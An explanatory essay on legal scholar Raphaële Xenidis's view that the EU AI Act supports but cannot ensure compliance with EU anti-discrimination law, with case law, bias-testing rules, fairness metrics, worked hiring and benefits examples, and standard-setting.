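# Raphaële Xenidis on bias and discrimination in the EU AI Act

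## Raphaële Xenidis, the AI Act and EU equality law

Raphaële Xenidis, a scholar of European law at Sciences Po Law School in Paris, studies algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when software that scores, ranks or selects people disadvantages them in ways that equality law prohibits. Public administrations in Europe use such software to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks and to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Private firms use it to screen applicants and decide on credit. EU equality law, most of which is older than the technology, prohibits the discrimination itself. The AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, sets rules for developing, selling and using AI systems. Xenidis argues that the Act helps organisations comply with equality law but cannot guarantee that they will.

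### Xenidis's work

Before turning to AI, Xenidis studied how judges reason in discrimination cases. Michigan Law's *Raphaële Xenidis*, a short biography from that period, describes a doctoral thesis on the subject, in progress at the European University Institute in Florence and the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in France. Xenidis then became a lecturer at Edinburgh and worked on PROFILE, an EU-funded research project on algorithmic profiling and its friction with EU equality law, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Dr Raphaële Xenidis*. Xenidis is now an assistant professor at Sciences Po, according to *Prof. Dr. Raphaële Xenidis*, a page from FAU, a German university that has hosted Xenidis as a guest professor.

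Xenidis's early writings on algorithms deal only with equality law. In *EU non-discrimination law in the era of artificial intelligence* (2020), she and Linda Senden, a professor of European law at Utrecht, examined how well existing EU equality law applies to machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from patterns in data. They found that the law already covers many cases in employment but provides less coverage elsewhere.

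A year later Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, described three mismatches between that law and the technology:

- Equality law examines characteristics such as sex and age one at a time, while profiling combines many of them. In *Parris* (2016), a scheme denied a survivor's pension to a man's male partner because the couple had not married before the man turned 60. Irish law had given same-sex couples no way to do so in time. The Court of Justice of the EU looked for age discrimination and for discrimination based on sexual orientation, found neither, and held that the combination could not amount to a category of its own.
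- The legal definition of direct discrimination presupposes that a person's characteristic caused the treatment. Machine learning relies on correlations.
- EU legislation protects a fixed list of characteristics, while an algorithm can sort people into groups that no legislator had in mind. An insurer might, for example, charge more to people with certain sleeping or eating habits.

Xenidis's remedy in 2021 was for judges to read existing concepts more generously. The AI Act did not yet exist, even as a proposal.

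The Act is central to Xenidis's (2025) report, *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published it. Equality bodies (public institutions that promote equal treatment and assist victims of discrimination) from Belgium, Finland and Portugal collaborated on it. The EU and the Council of Europe funded the work, but Xenidis alone is responsible for the contents, so the argument is not an official position of either. The report concentrates on systems in public administrations and deals secondarily with private users such as large temporary work agencies. It also covers simple rule-based systems that fall outside the legal definition of AI, because a fixed scoring rule can discriminate too.

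### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act ties its duties to the risk that a system poses. Article 5 prohibits the practices in the highest risk category, such as sorting individuals by biometric data, like images of their faces, to infer their race or sexual orientation. Xenidis accepts that these bans address important risks of discrimination, but notes critics' objection that the exceptions for law enforcement authorities are broad.

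Most of the Act's technical and organisational duties apply to the next category, high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety legislation listed in Annex I already covers, such as lifts and toys. The others, which matter more for discrimination, are used in areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A tool that ranks job applicants is a typical example.

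Below that level, some systems are subject only to transparency duties. Chatbot users, for example, must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, are largely unregulated. General-purpose models, which developers can build into many different applications, have separate rules.

Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The company behind the system decides whether the exemption applies and documents its assessment. National authorities may ask to see the assessment but have no general duty to do so, and Xenidis warns that companies could use the exemption widely to "de-risk" their products. However, a system that profiles individuals in an Annex III area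 always counts as high-risk, which should keep many of the scoring tools that worry Xenidis in the category.

The Act divides responsibility mainly between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a software company sells a ranking tool to a public employment agency, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An administration that builds a system for its own use is both. Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which must manage risks, examine data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that humans can oversee it. Deployers that are public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems.

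### When the duties apply

None of the high-risk duties just described applies yet. Xenidis's report gives August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. Xenidis last consulted the report's online sources on 10 November 2025. Nine days later the European Commission proposed amending the Act, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory arrangements.

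Under the amended *Article 113* of the Act, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the areas of Annex III, such as employment and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under Annex I, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities have longer to comply, until August 2030. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the amendment left this date unchanged. AI components of the EU's own large databases, including those for border control, have until the end of 2030. The delay is therefore longest in the public sector, on which Xenidis concentrates.

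Most of the bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. From 2 December 2026, new bans added by the amending regulation will also apply to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A jobseeker or benefit claimant disadvantaged by a high-risk system today still has to rely mainly on equality law and data protection law.

### What equality law prohibits

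EU equality law prohibits bias, a systematic skew in a system's data, design or outputs, only when it meets a legal definition of discrimination. Xenidis and Senden observe that algorithms discriminate all the time, in the sense of drawing distinctions. The law intervenes when a distinction harms people on a protected ground, such as sex or ethnic origin.

The definitions are in a group of EU directives, which member states must carry over into national law. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person, real or hypothetical, in a comparable situation. EU law excuses such treatment only in listed cases, such as a genuine requirement of the job, and the Court of Justice reads these narrowly. In *Bougnaoui* (2017) it held that an employer could not rely on customers' wish not to deal with an employee who wore a hijab. Xenidis and Senden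 apply the same reasoning to platforms that calculate pay from customer ratings, arguing that the law should not allow prejudiced ratings to lower a worker's income.

A rule that looks neutral is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Suppose an employer trains a program to recommend promotions, removing each employee's sex from the data but leaving in average working hours. The program will tend to rank women lower, because on average they do more unpaid care and so work fewer paid hours. The Court of Justice considered a similar pattern in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), where it held that excluding part-time workers from benefits could amount to indirect sex discrimination if this affected far more women than men.

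Cases of both direct and indirect discrimination have already arisen. In Finland, a financial company refused a customer online credit after scoring the risk of default from data that included gender, language, age and place of residence. The national equality tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. In the Netherlands, the agency that pays student grants used a risk profile to help decide whom to investigate for fraud. Students with a non-European migration background received higher scores, and staff selected them more often for home visits. The agency acknowledged the pattern, which Xenidis classes as indirect discrimination. The classification matters because an organisation accused of indirect discrimination can try to justify its rule on almost any legitimate aim, while there are few defences to direct discrimination.

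The directives protect six grounds, but they do not protect them equally. Coverage is widest in employment and patchy beyond it:

| Protected ground | Employment | Goods and services | Social protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes, in social security |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No |

These gaps matter for the systems that Xenidis studies. Fifteen French organisations have challenged, before France's highest administrative court, an algorithm that the family benefits agency uses to choose whom to check for fraud and error. They allege discrimination based on sex, family status, age and disability, among other grounds. The directives do not prohibit age or disability discrimination in social security, and family status is not one of the six protected grounds. National law can and often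 does go further than the directives, so claimants may still have a remedy, but protection then varies between countries. The Commission proposed in 2008 to extend protection on the four less protected grounds to goods and services, and in 2025 Xenidis still listed that gap among the shortcomings of EU law.

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is broader. Article 21 prohibits discrimination "based on any ground such as" sex, race, social origin, genetic features, language, property, birth, disability or age, among other listed grounds. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a court could in principle use Article 21 to protect a group that an algorithm repeatedly disadvantages and that no directive mentions.

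Xenidis favoured this route in 2021 but acknowledged its obstacles. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, and the Court of Justice has been reluctant to add grounds. In *Kaltoft* (2014), where a worker alleged dismissal for obesity, the Court refused to extend the list by analogy, although it accepted that obesity could lead to a disability if it hindered the person's participation in working life. Later decisions partly help, since the Court has allowed individuals to invoke Article 21 directly against private parties. But none of these decisions yet holds that an algorithmic category deserves protection of its own, so the Charter's open list is still only a possible remedy.

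### The thesis and the disputes that follow from it

Xenidis describes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as technical safeguards that "support – but cannot ensure" compliance with anti-discrimination law. They help because a provider who has examined the data and documented the risks is more likely to notice a problem before it harms anyone, and the documents may later help a victim or an equality body build a case.

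The AI Act's high-risk requirements are mostly procedures that a provider carries out on a system, while equality law concerns how an employer, a bank or a public authority has treated people, whatever procedures came before. A provider can therefore complete every step that the Act requires and sell a ranking tool to an agency that then breaches equality law by using it. Equality law also applies to systems that the Act leaves unregulated, provided that it covers the ground of discrimination and the field in question.

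As a statement of the law, this is hard to contest. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission similarly notes that using a system the Act permits may still be unlawful under other EU rules, including those against discrimination. The disagreement is over how much the safeguards achieve in practice. Lawyers and computer scientists dispute whether the bias checks that Article 10 of the Act requires can prevent discrimination, and whether a law modelled on product safety, in which companies can show compliance by following technical standards, can secure a fundamental right. Enforcement is also a problem, because it is unclear who can detect and prove a breach when the people affected may not know that an algorithm played any part in the decision.

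## Whether checking data for bias can prevent discrimination

Article 10, the AI Act's most direct provision on bias, obliges providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and act on what they find. Xenidis doubts that this is enough to prevent discrimination, because much of it has sources outside the data and because a measured disparity does not by itself show a breach of equality law.

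### What Article 10 requires

Developers typically use three sets of data: one to train a model, one to adjust it (validation data) and one to see how it performs on new cases (testing data). Article 10 covers all three. For systems that involve no training, it covers only the testing data.

Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Article 10(2)(g) requires the provider to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases identified.

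These provisions do not specify a fairness metric, which is a formula for comparing how a system treats different groups. They also set no threshold for when a disparity is too large and do not list the groups a provider must compare. Xenidis urges equality bodies to watch how the technical standards now being prepared fill these gaps.

Article 15(4) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, but only in systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. For example, if a benefits agency sends inspectors mainly to households that a model flags, the inspectors will find fraud mainly in those households, and a model that learns from their findings will flag similar households more often.

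### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider cannot compare outcomes between ethnic groups without some information about ethnic origin. EU data protection law generally forbids the processing of such special categories of data, which also include health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the original Act therefore made an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The amending regulation of July 2026 deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, with the same conditions:

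- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
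- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Xenidis objected that the original exception covered only high-risk systems, although equality law applies to systems in every risk category. She also found it unclear whether equality bodies could rely on the exception when testing a system for discrimination.

The amendment largely removes the restriction to high-risk systems. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, deployers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data to look for bias, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National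 Law Review. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the lawmakers' final agreement restored the "strict necessity" standard.

Article 4a creates no obligation to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. It also leaves out simple scoring rules that do not count as AI. It is unclear whether equality bodies can rely on the article, because it mentions only providers and deployers, and an equality body that tests someone else's system is normally neither. Providers also appear unable to share the data with equality bodies, because the article requires that no other party gain access.

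The exception already applies, so that providers can prepare before the duty to examine data begins.

### Bias from outside the data

Xenidis lists unrepresentative or prejudiced data as only one source of discrimination. Another is the design of the model, because developers decide what it should predict, which factors it may use and what score triggers a decision. Xenidis notes that in welfare fraud detection, both the category of "risk" and the factors used to predict it can reflect old stereotypes about people in poverty.

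The choice of target variable, which is what the model predicts, is especially important. An employer wants to know who will be a good employee, and a hospital wants to know who needs care, but neither can measure this directly, so developers use something already on record. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that uses past healthcare costs to estimate healthcare needs. If discrimination has kept a group from getting care, less has been spent on its members, and the model will underestimate their needs even if every figure in the data is correct.

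Removing ethnic origin or sex from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other variables can act as proxies for them. In 2021 Xenidis cited an algorithm that used the distance between home and workplace to predict how long workers would stay in a job. It disproportionately disadvantaged workers from ethnic minorities. Developers can remove the obvious proxies too, but Weerts and colleagues point out that a model will probably reproduce the same pattern through subtler ones, and that each removal may make it less accurate.

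Combinations of characteristics are even harder to check. Xenidis cites a study in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The systems' error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men. The systems misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A provider that tested only for sex, or only for skin colour, would have missed how badly the systems performed for this group.

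### Why proxy cases fit the law poorly

When a model disadvantages people through a proxy, a court must first decide whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. The Court of Justice treats a proxy as direct discrimination if it is inseparable from a protected ground. It held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to employ a woman because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination. The Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin in *Jyske Finans* (2017), where a lender required an extra identity check from an EU citizen born outside the EU.

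Postcode is less closely linked to ethnic origin than country of birth is, so a court would probably treat the use of postcodes as indirect discrimination, which the organisation could try to justify. Xenidis considers this open-ended defence poorly suited to opaque systems, because judging it requires closely examining the context and how the system works. Yet direct discrimination is often hard to establish when an algorithm is involved.

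In Xenidis's view, algorithmic discrimination has features of both direct and indirect discrimination. A model may sort people almost exactly by ethnic origin, as in the direct kind, while using only variables that look neutral, as in the indirect kind. The line between the two is also uncertain. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) discuss an Amazon recruitment tool that marked down applicants who had attended a women's college. They follow other scholars in asking whether that criterion even appears neutral. If a court had decided that it did not, Amazon could not have relied on the tool's accuracy as a general justification.

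### A hypothetical hiring model

Suppose a software company sells a model that selects job applicants for interview. The model has learned from past personnel records that people from certain postcodes stay longer in their jobs. An employer uses the model on 1,000 applicants and invites 240 of the 800 from the ethnic majority (30%) and 30 of the 200 from an ethnic minority (15%).

Under Article 10, the software company must examine its data for bias before it sells the model. It could run the model on testing data and, if it meets the conditions of Article 4a, use information on ethnic origin to compare the results. If it found a similar gap, it would have to take appropriate measures, such as removing postcode or changing what the model predicts. Article 10 does not specify how small the gap must become.

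A court hearing a claim against the employer would first consider whether EU law covers the case. It does, because EU law prohibits discrimination based on ethnic origin in employment. Since postcode is probably not inseparable from ethnic origin, the court would next consider whether using it puts the minority at a particular disadvantage. The law sets no fixed percentage for this. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for claiming compensation after dismissal. The Court of Justice did not think this gap showed, on the face of it, that a considerably smaller percentage of women met the condition. The women's rate was about nine-tenths of the men's. In the hiring example, the minority's rate is half the majority's, which makes the case for a particular disadvantage much stronger.

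The employer could still try to justify the model, perhaps by arguing that it reduces staff turnover. The court would have to decide whether postcode helps to predict who will stay, and whether a less discriminatory method, such as asking applicants about their availability, would work as well. Weerts and colleagues warn that a court might accept a model's accuracy on test data as a justification. But if the records are biased, that accuracy measures only how well the model reproduces them.

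The same figures can hide a problem of combined grounds. Suppose that they break down by sex as follows:

| Invited to interview | Ethnic majority | Ethnic minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 135 of 500 (27%) |
| Women | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 135 of 500 (27%) |
| Total | 240 of 800 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 270 of 1,000 (27%) |

A check for sex bias alone would show no gap, since the model invites 27% of men and 27% of women. A check for ethnic bias would show a gap, but it would give the minority's invitation rate as 15%, although the rate for minority women is only 5%. Article 10 does not specify whether the provider must test combinations of characteristics such as sex and ethnic origin. In court, these women could claim discrimination based on ethnic origin, but after *Parris* they could not count on the judges to recognise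 the combination as a separate form of discrimination.

### Why a fairness metric cannot settle legality

A metric would give providers a clear target, and computer scientists have proposed many. Weerts and colleagues compare three prominent ones:

- Demographic parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. The hiring model fails, at 30% against 15%.
- Equalised odds requires equal error rates: the model must wrongly reject suitable applicants, and wrongly accept unsuitable ones, equally often in each group.
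- Equal calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. If 70% of majority applicants with a score of 0.7 prove suitable, so should 70% of minority applicants with that score.

When the groups differ in the share of people recorded as suitable, a model generally cannot satisfy all three. Suppose the employer recorded exactly the 270 invited applicants as suitable. The model then makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalised odds, even though it invites minority applicants half as often.

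The right metric depends on whether one thinks the records are a fair basis for decisions. Equalised odds assumes they are, while demographic parity disregards the recorded difference because the records are thought to be wrong or to reflect past injustice. Weerts and colleagues conclude that "legal compliance cannot translate into a single threshold or fairness metric", because judges weigh the context and the reasons for a disparity and rarely rely on statistics.

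For example, *YS v NK* (2020) concerned a cut to large pensions that affected more men than women. In an opinion advising the Court, the Advocate General attributed any such effect to men still earning more and holding more management posts. On that reasoning, an imbalance in the numbers is not a particular disadvantage if it merely reflects an advantage men already have.

Metrics can nevertheless be useful as evidence. Weerts and colleagues note that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, who also think equality law cannot be automated, have proposed a metric modelled on how the Court of Justice compares groups. But using a metric as a target can produce perverse results. The employer in the example could achieve demographic parity by inviting only 120 majority applicants, which would make the rate 15% for both groups without benefiting anyone in the minority. The Court has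 rejected this kind of levelling down, holding in *Cresco* (2019) that an employer must extend a benefit to the disadvantaged group.

### When a correction counts as positive action

If the employer instead kept the 270 interviews and invited 27% of each group, it would interview 216 majority applicants and 54 minority applicants. That would move 24 interviews from majority to minority applicants. The simplest method is to lower the required score for minority applicants, but then two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their ethnic origin.

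This resembles a quota, which EU law treats as positive action, meaning a measure that favours a disadvantaged group to make up for past discrimination. The Court of Justice allows such preferences only within narrow limits. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar rule because a man could still be chosen if his individual circumstances justified it. Weerts and colleagues infer that separate score thresholds would probably be unlawful in most cases. An employer might be able to treat applicants whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified and prefer the minority applicant, if someone genuinely reviews each case.

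But their main argument is that many corrections are not positive action. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the original scores were neutral. If past recruiters underrated minority applicants, a model trained on their decisions will too, and correcting the scores removes the majority's unfair advantage. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view of Breeze, a dating app that recommended dark-skinned and non-Dutch users less often. It found that adjusting the algorithm would not be preferential treatment and that the company was obliged to act.

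A provider cannot tell from past hiring data alone whether a gap comes from recruiters' prejudice or from real differences in qualifications, which may themselves result from unequal schooling. It needs outside evidence, such as research on discrimination in that industry. Weerts and colleagues therefore prefer to address a known cause, above all by choosing a better target variable, rather than apply formulas that simply equalise selection rates and may overcorrect.

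Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to mitigate bias but does not specify which corrections equality law allows. A provider that adjusts scores by ethnic origin to meet that duty could expose its customers to claims from rejected applicants. Changing the target or removing a proxy carries less legal risk.

### Whether the Act can connect the two fields

Luca Deck and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, are more hopeful about the Act. They think it could connect the technical work on fairness that developers do while building a system with equality law, which courts usually apply after the harm has occurred. The hiring example supports them up to a point. Without Article 10, the software company might never have compared ethnic groups, and that comparison gave it a chance to remove postcode before anyone lost an interview.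 Xenidis also credits the Act with this kind of support for equality law.

Kristof Meding (2025), in *It's Complicated*, points out that the Act gives more weight to a system's inputs than to its outputs. The two overlap, since a provider can run a model on testing data and compare the outputs. But those results may not hold where the system is used. If the software company tests its model on data from a city where all ethnic groups live in the same districts, postcode will reveal little about ethnicity and the check may find no gap. An employer in a segregated city could then buy the same model and invite minority applicants half as often. Article 4a now allows that employer, if its conditions are met, to use data on ethnic origin to look for the problem, but does not require it to look.

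## Whether risk rules and technical standards can secure a fundamental right

The AI Act takes its method from product safety law, which regulates goods such as toys and lifts. The provider of a high-risk system looks for risks, reduces them, tests the system and can then sell it throughout the EU. Xenidis doubts that this method can secure the right to non-discrimination. Some systems fall outside the rules, and providers may leave some risk in place. Industry largely writes the technical standards, which may overlook groups that only national law protects.

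### The case for product-style rules

People usually invoke equality law after they have suffered a disadvantage. A job applicant rejected by software has to suspect discrimination, find evidence and bring a claim. By the time a court decides, the same software may have rejected thousands of others.

The AI Act requires the provider to act before anyone uses the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text, sets out the steps in Article 9. The provider must:

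- identify and analyse foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimate those risks, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that come to light once the system is on the market;
- adopt measures to address the risks.

The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so that the provider cannot choose a metric after seeing which ones the system passes.

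A single set of rules also spares companies from redesigning a product for each country. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, translate the legal requirements into technical specifications. This benefits equality because a small software company without a discrimination lawyer gets a list of things to do, and an authority can check whether the company did them.

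### Systems outside the high-risk rules

These advantages exist only where the rules apply. Xenidis first objects to the Article 6(3) exemption, which providers can apply to their own systems without systematic control. It covers systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, improve work a human has already completed, or detect departures from earlier decision patterns.

The rule that profiling systems always remain high-risk greatly narrows this loophole but does not close it. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like people's work performance, finances or behaviour. Suppose a migration office uses software to translate asylum seekers' documents before a caseworker reads them. The provider might call this a preparatory task. If the software translates some languages badly, people who speak them may appear to contradict themselves, even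 though it has profiled nobody.

Providers that rely on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty, but the legislators kept it and reduced the information required. The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But the translation software would appear in a section for migration and law enforcement that only the Commission and national authorities can read.

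Another gap results from the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Suppose staff at a benefits agency write a table that gives claimants 20 points for a recent change of address and 30 for living in certain postcodes. The computer only adds up the points, so the system may not count as AI. If it does not, the rule on profiling would not help, because the Act's duties apply only to AI. This gap could matter a good deal in practice, since Xenidis observes that public administrations seem to use simpler automated systems like this more widely than AI they have developed themselves.

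Xenidis suggests that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in 2024, could help with exempted systems because it starts from rights instead of risk categories. Article 10 obliges states that join the convention to ensure that AI activities respect equality and to take measures against existing inequalities. HUDERIA, a non-binding assessment method that accompanies the convention, also covers whether an authority should use AI for a task at all. The convention had not entered into force when Xenidis wrote. It also uses nearly the same definition of AI as the Act, so it would probably not cover the points table either.

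### Acceptable risk and the Charter

For systems that fall under the high-risk rules, Article 9(5) allows some risk to remain if this residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

Xenidis contrasts this with Article 52(1) of the Charter, under which any limit on a right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. The limit must also be necessary and proportionate, and must serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. Xenidis sees a tension between the two provisions and thinks the Court of Justice may have to clarify how they relate.

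Article 9(5) of the AI Act and Article 52(1) of the Charter largely deal with different questions. Article 9(5) concerns a provider deciding whether a product is ready for sale, when nobody knows exactly what will go wrong. Article 52(1) concerns an actual restriction of someone's rights. No fraud-detection system is free of errors, and the Charter does not forbid selling a product merely because it might one day contribute to discrimination. But the provider's judgement that the product is ready does not allow a benefits agency to discriminate.

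The conflict becomes real when the provider can already see the disparity. Suppose a system screens 10,000 benefit claimants, of whom 400 belong to an ethnic minority:

| Claimants | Number | Wrongly flagged for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 9,600 | 96 (1%) |
| Ethnic minority | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 136 (1.4%) |

Minority claimants are ten times as likely to face a wrongful investigation, but a provider that looked only at the overall error rate of 1.4% might consider it acceptable. The disparity will probably recur each time the agency runs the system, so it is more an expected result than a risk. Equality law would require the agency to justify the difference. If the system used ethnic origin itself, the discrimination would be direct and the agency could not rely on a general justification.

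Other parts of Article 9 reduce the problem. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, so it cannot accept a disparity that better design would remove. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm vulnerable groups. But Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably address through design, development or technical information. Prejudice among the caseworkers who act on the scores may therefore fall outside it.

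EU legislation must be interpreted in line with the Charter, so a court could hold that a foreseeable breach of equality law is never an acceptable residual risk. Courts have not had the chance to rule on this because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

For now, providers decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft standard on the subject, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its introduction describes the approach as "product-safety-focused", and the standard takes some of its terms from one for medical devices. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning it offers guidance and adds no requirements.

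### Who writes the standards

Under Article 40, once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard satisfies the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, but Xenidis expects this presumption of conformity to give them a strong incentive to follow the standards.

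JTC 21, a joint committee that the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Xenidis points out that most participants come from industry, which can afford to send people, while civil society groups often cannot. The committee may therefore know more about technology than about human rights law. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 outside organisations with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. They can comment on drafts, while countries vote on them.

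People outside the committee see little of the work until late. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing projects, and the process includes a public enquiry. That enquiry may now have less influence on the text. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip the final vote if the enquiry result was positive. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If an equality body points out a missing group during the enquiry, the first version could therefore be published without a correction. They call the measure exceptional and temporary.

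In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled in favour of public access to harmonised standards on toy safety. Xenidis is unsure whether finished AI standards will be as accessible, and whether access will be free. The ruling probably covers them, since the Court relied on the legal effects of harmonised standards rather than on anything specific to toys. But drafts have no such effects, so the ruling does little for anyone who wants to change a standard before it is adopted.

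The Commission has some control over the standards. It requests them, decides whether to publish their references, and under Article 41 can adopt its own specifications if they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. How well it supervises the process is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about transparency and inclusiveness. The Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission's February 2026 reply had clarified several key aspects of its role.

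The standards most relevant to discrimination are still unfinished. The committee completed its risk-management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), before opening it to enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the position in July 2026:

| Subject | Standard | Status |
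|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development; draft at enquiry since May |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development |

Even the quality-management standard did not yet carry a presumption of conformity in June 2026, when CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it as not harmonised under the Act.

Xenidis also studies the drafting process itself. In *Standardising Equality in the Algorithmic Society*, Xenidis and Fahimi (2025) observe that the EU has used technical standards for product safety before, but never to help companies comply with fundamental rights. They propose to study how standardisation changes what equality means, for instance when an open-ended right has to become something an engineer can measure. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report findings. Xenidis and Fahimi lead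 a working group that is pursuing this agenda with lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, according to *Standardising Justice in the Algorithmic Society*, a page from the German research institute CAIS.

### When national law protects more people

The equality directives and the AI Act also differ in how much freedom they leave to member states. The directives set minimum rules, so a country may protect more grounds than the six in EU law. The Act, at least in part, sets maximum rules. Where it regulates a matter fully, a country may not add its own requirements, which allows a compliant product to circulate freely.

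Finland, for example, prohibits discrimination based on language, which is not one of the six grounds. Suppose a German company develops a credit-scoring system and tests it only on those six grounds, because the relevant standard requires no more. It finds no problem and sells the system to a Finnish bank. The model has learned from old repayment records to give Finnish speakers lower scores than Swedish speakers. The example is plausible, since language was among the data used to score the customer in the Finnish credit case.

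The bank could be liable under Finnish law even though the system met the standard, and it would have no test results on language that could reveal the problem. The Act does give the bank another chance to notice, because deployers of credit-scoring systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use the systems. But the bank would find the problem only if it thought to check for language and had the data to do so.

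Finland probably could not solve this by requiring every provider to test for language, to the extent that the Act already regulates providers' duties. But Article 2(11) lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so Finland would have more room to require such tests from employers than from banks.

Xenidis considers several ways the standards could deal with protected grounds, none fully satisfactory. If they cover only the six EU grounds, providers may miss discrimination that national law prohibits. If they use the Charter's longer list, some national laws will still cover additional grounds. If they name no grounds at all, bias testing may achieve very little. The draft on risk management discusses how fundamental rights protection varies, but only in its informative annex.

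Xenidis maintains that conformity with the Act never displaces equality law, whatever the standards contain. The presumption in Article 40 covers only the Act's own requirements. A bank accused of discrimination cannot use it to prove that it treated a customer lawfully, and a country's wider protection does not become an unlawful trade barrier just because a product has passed the Act's checks.

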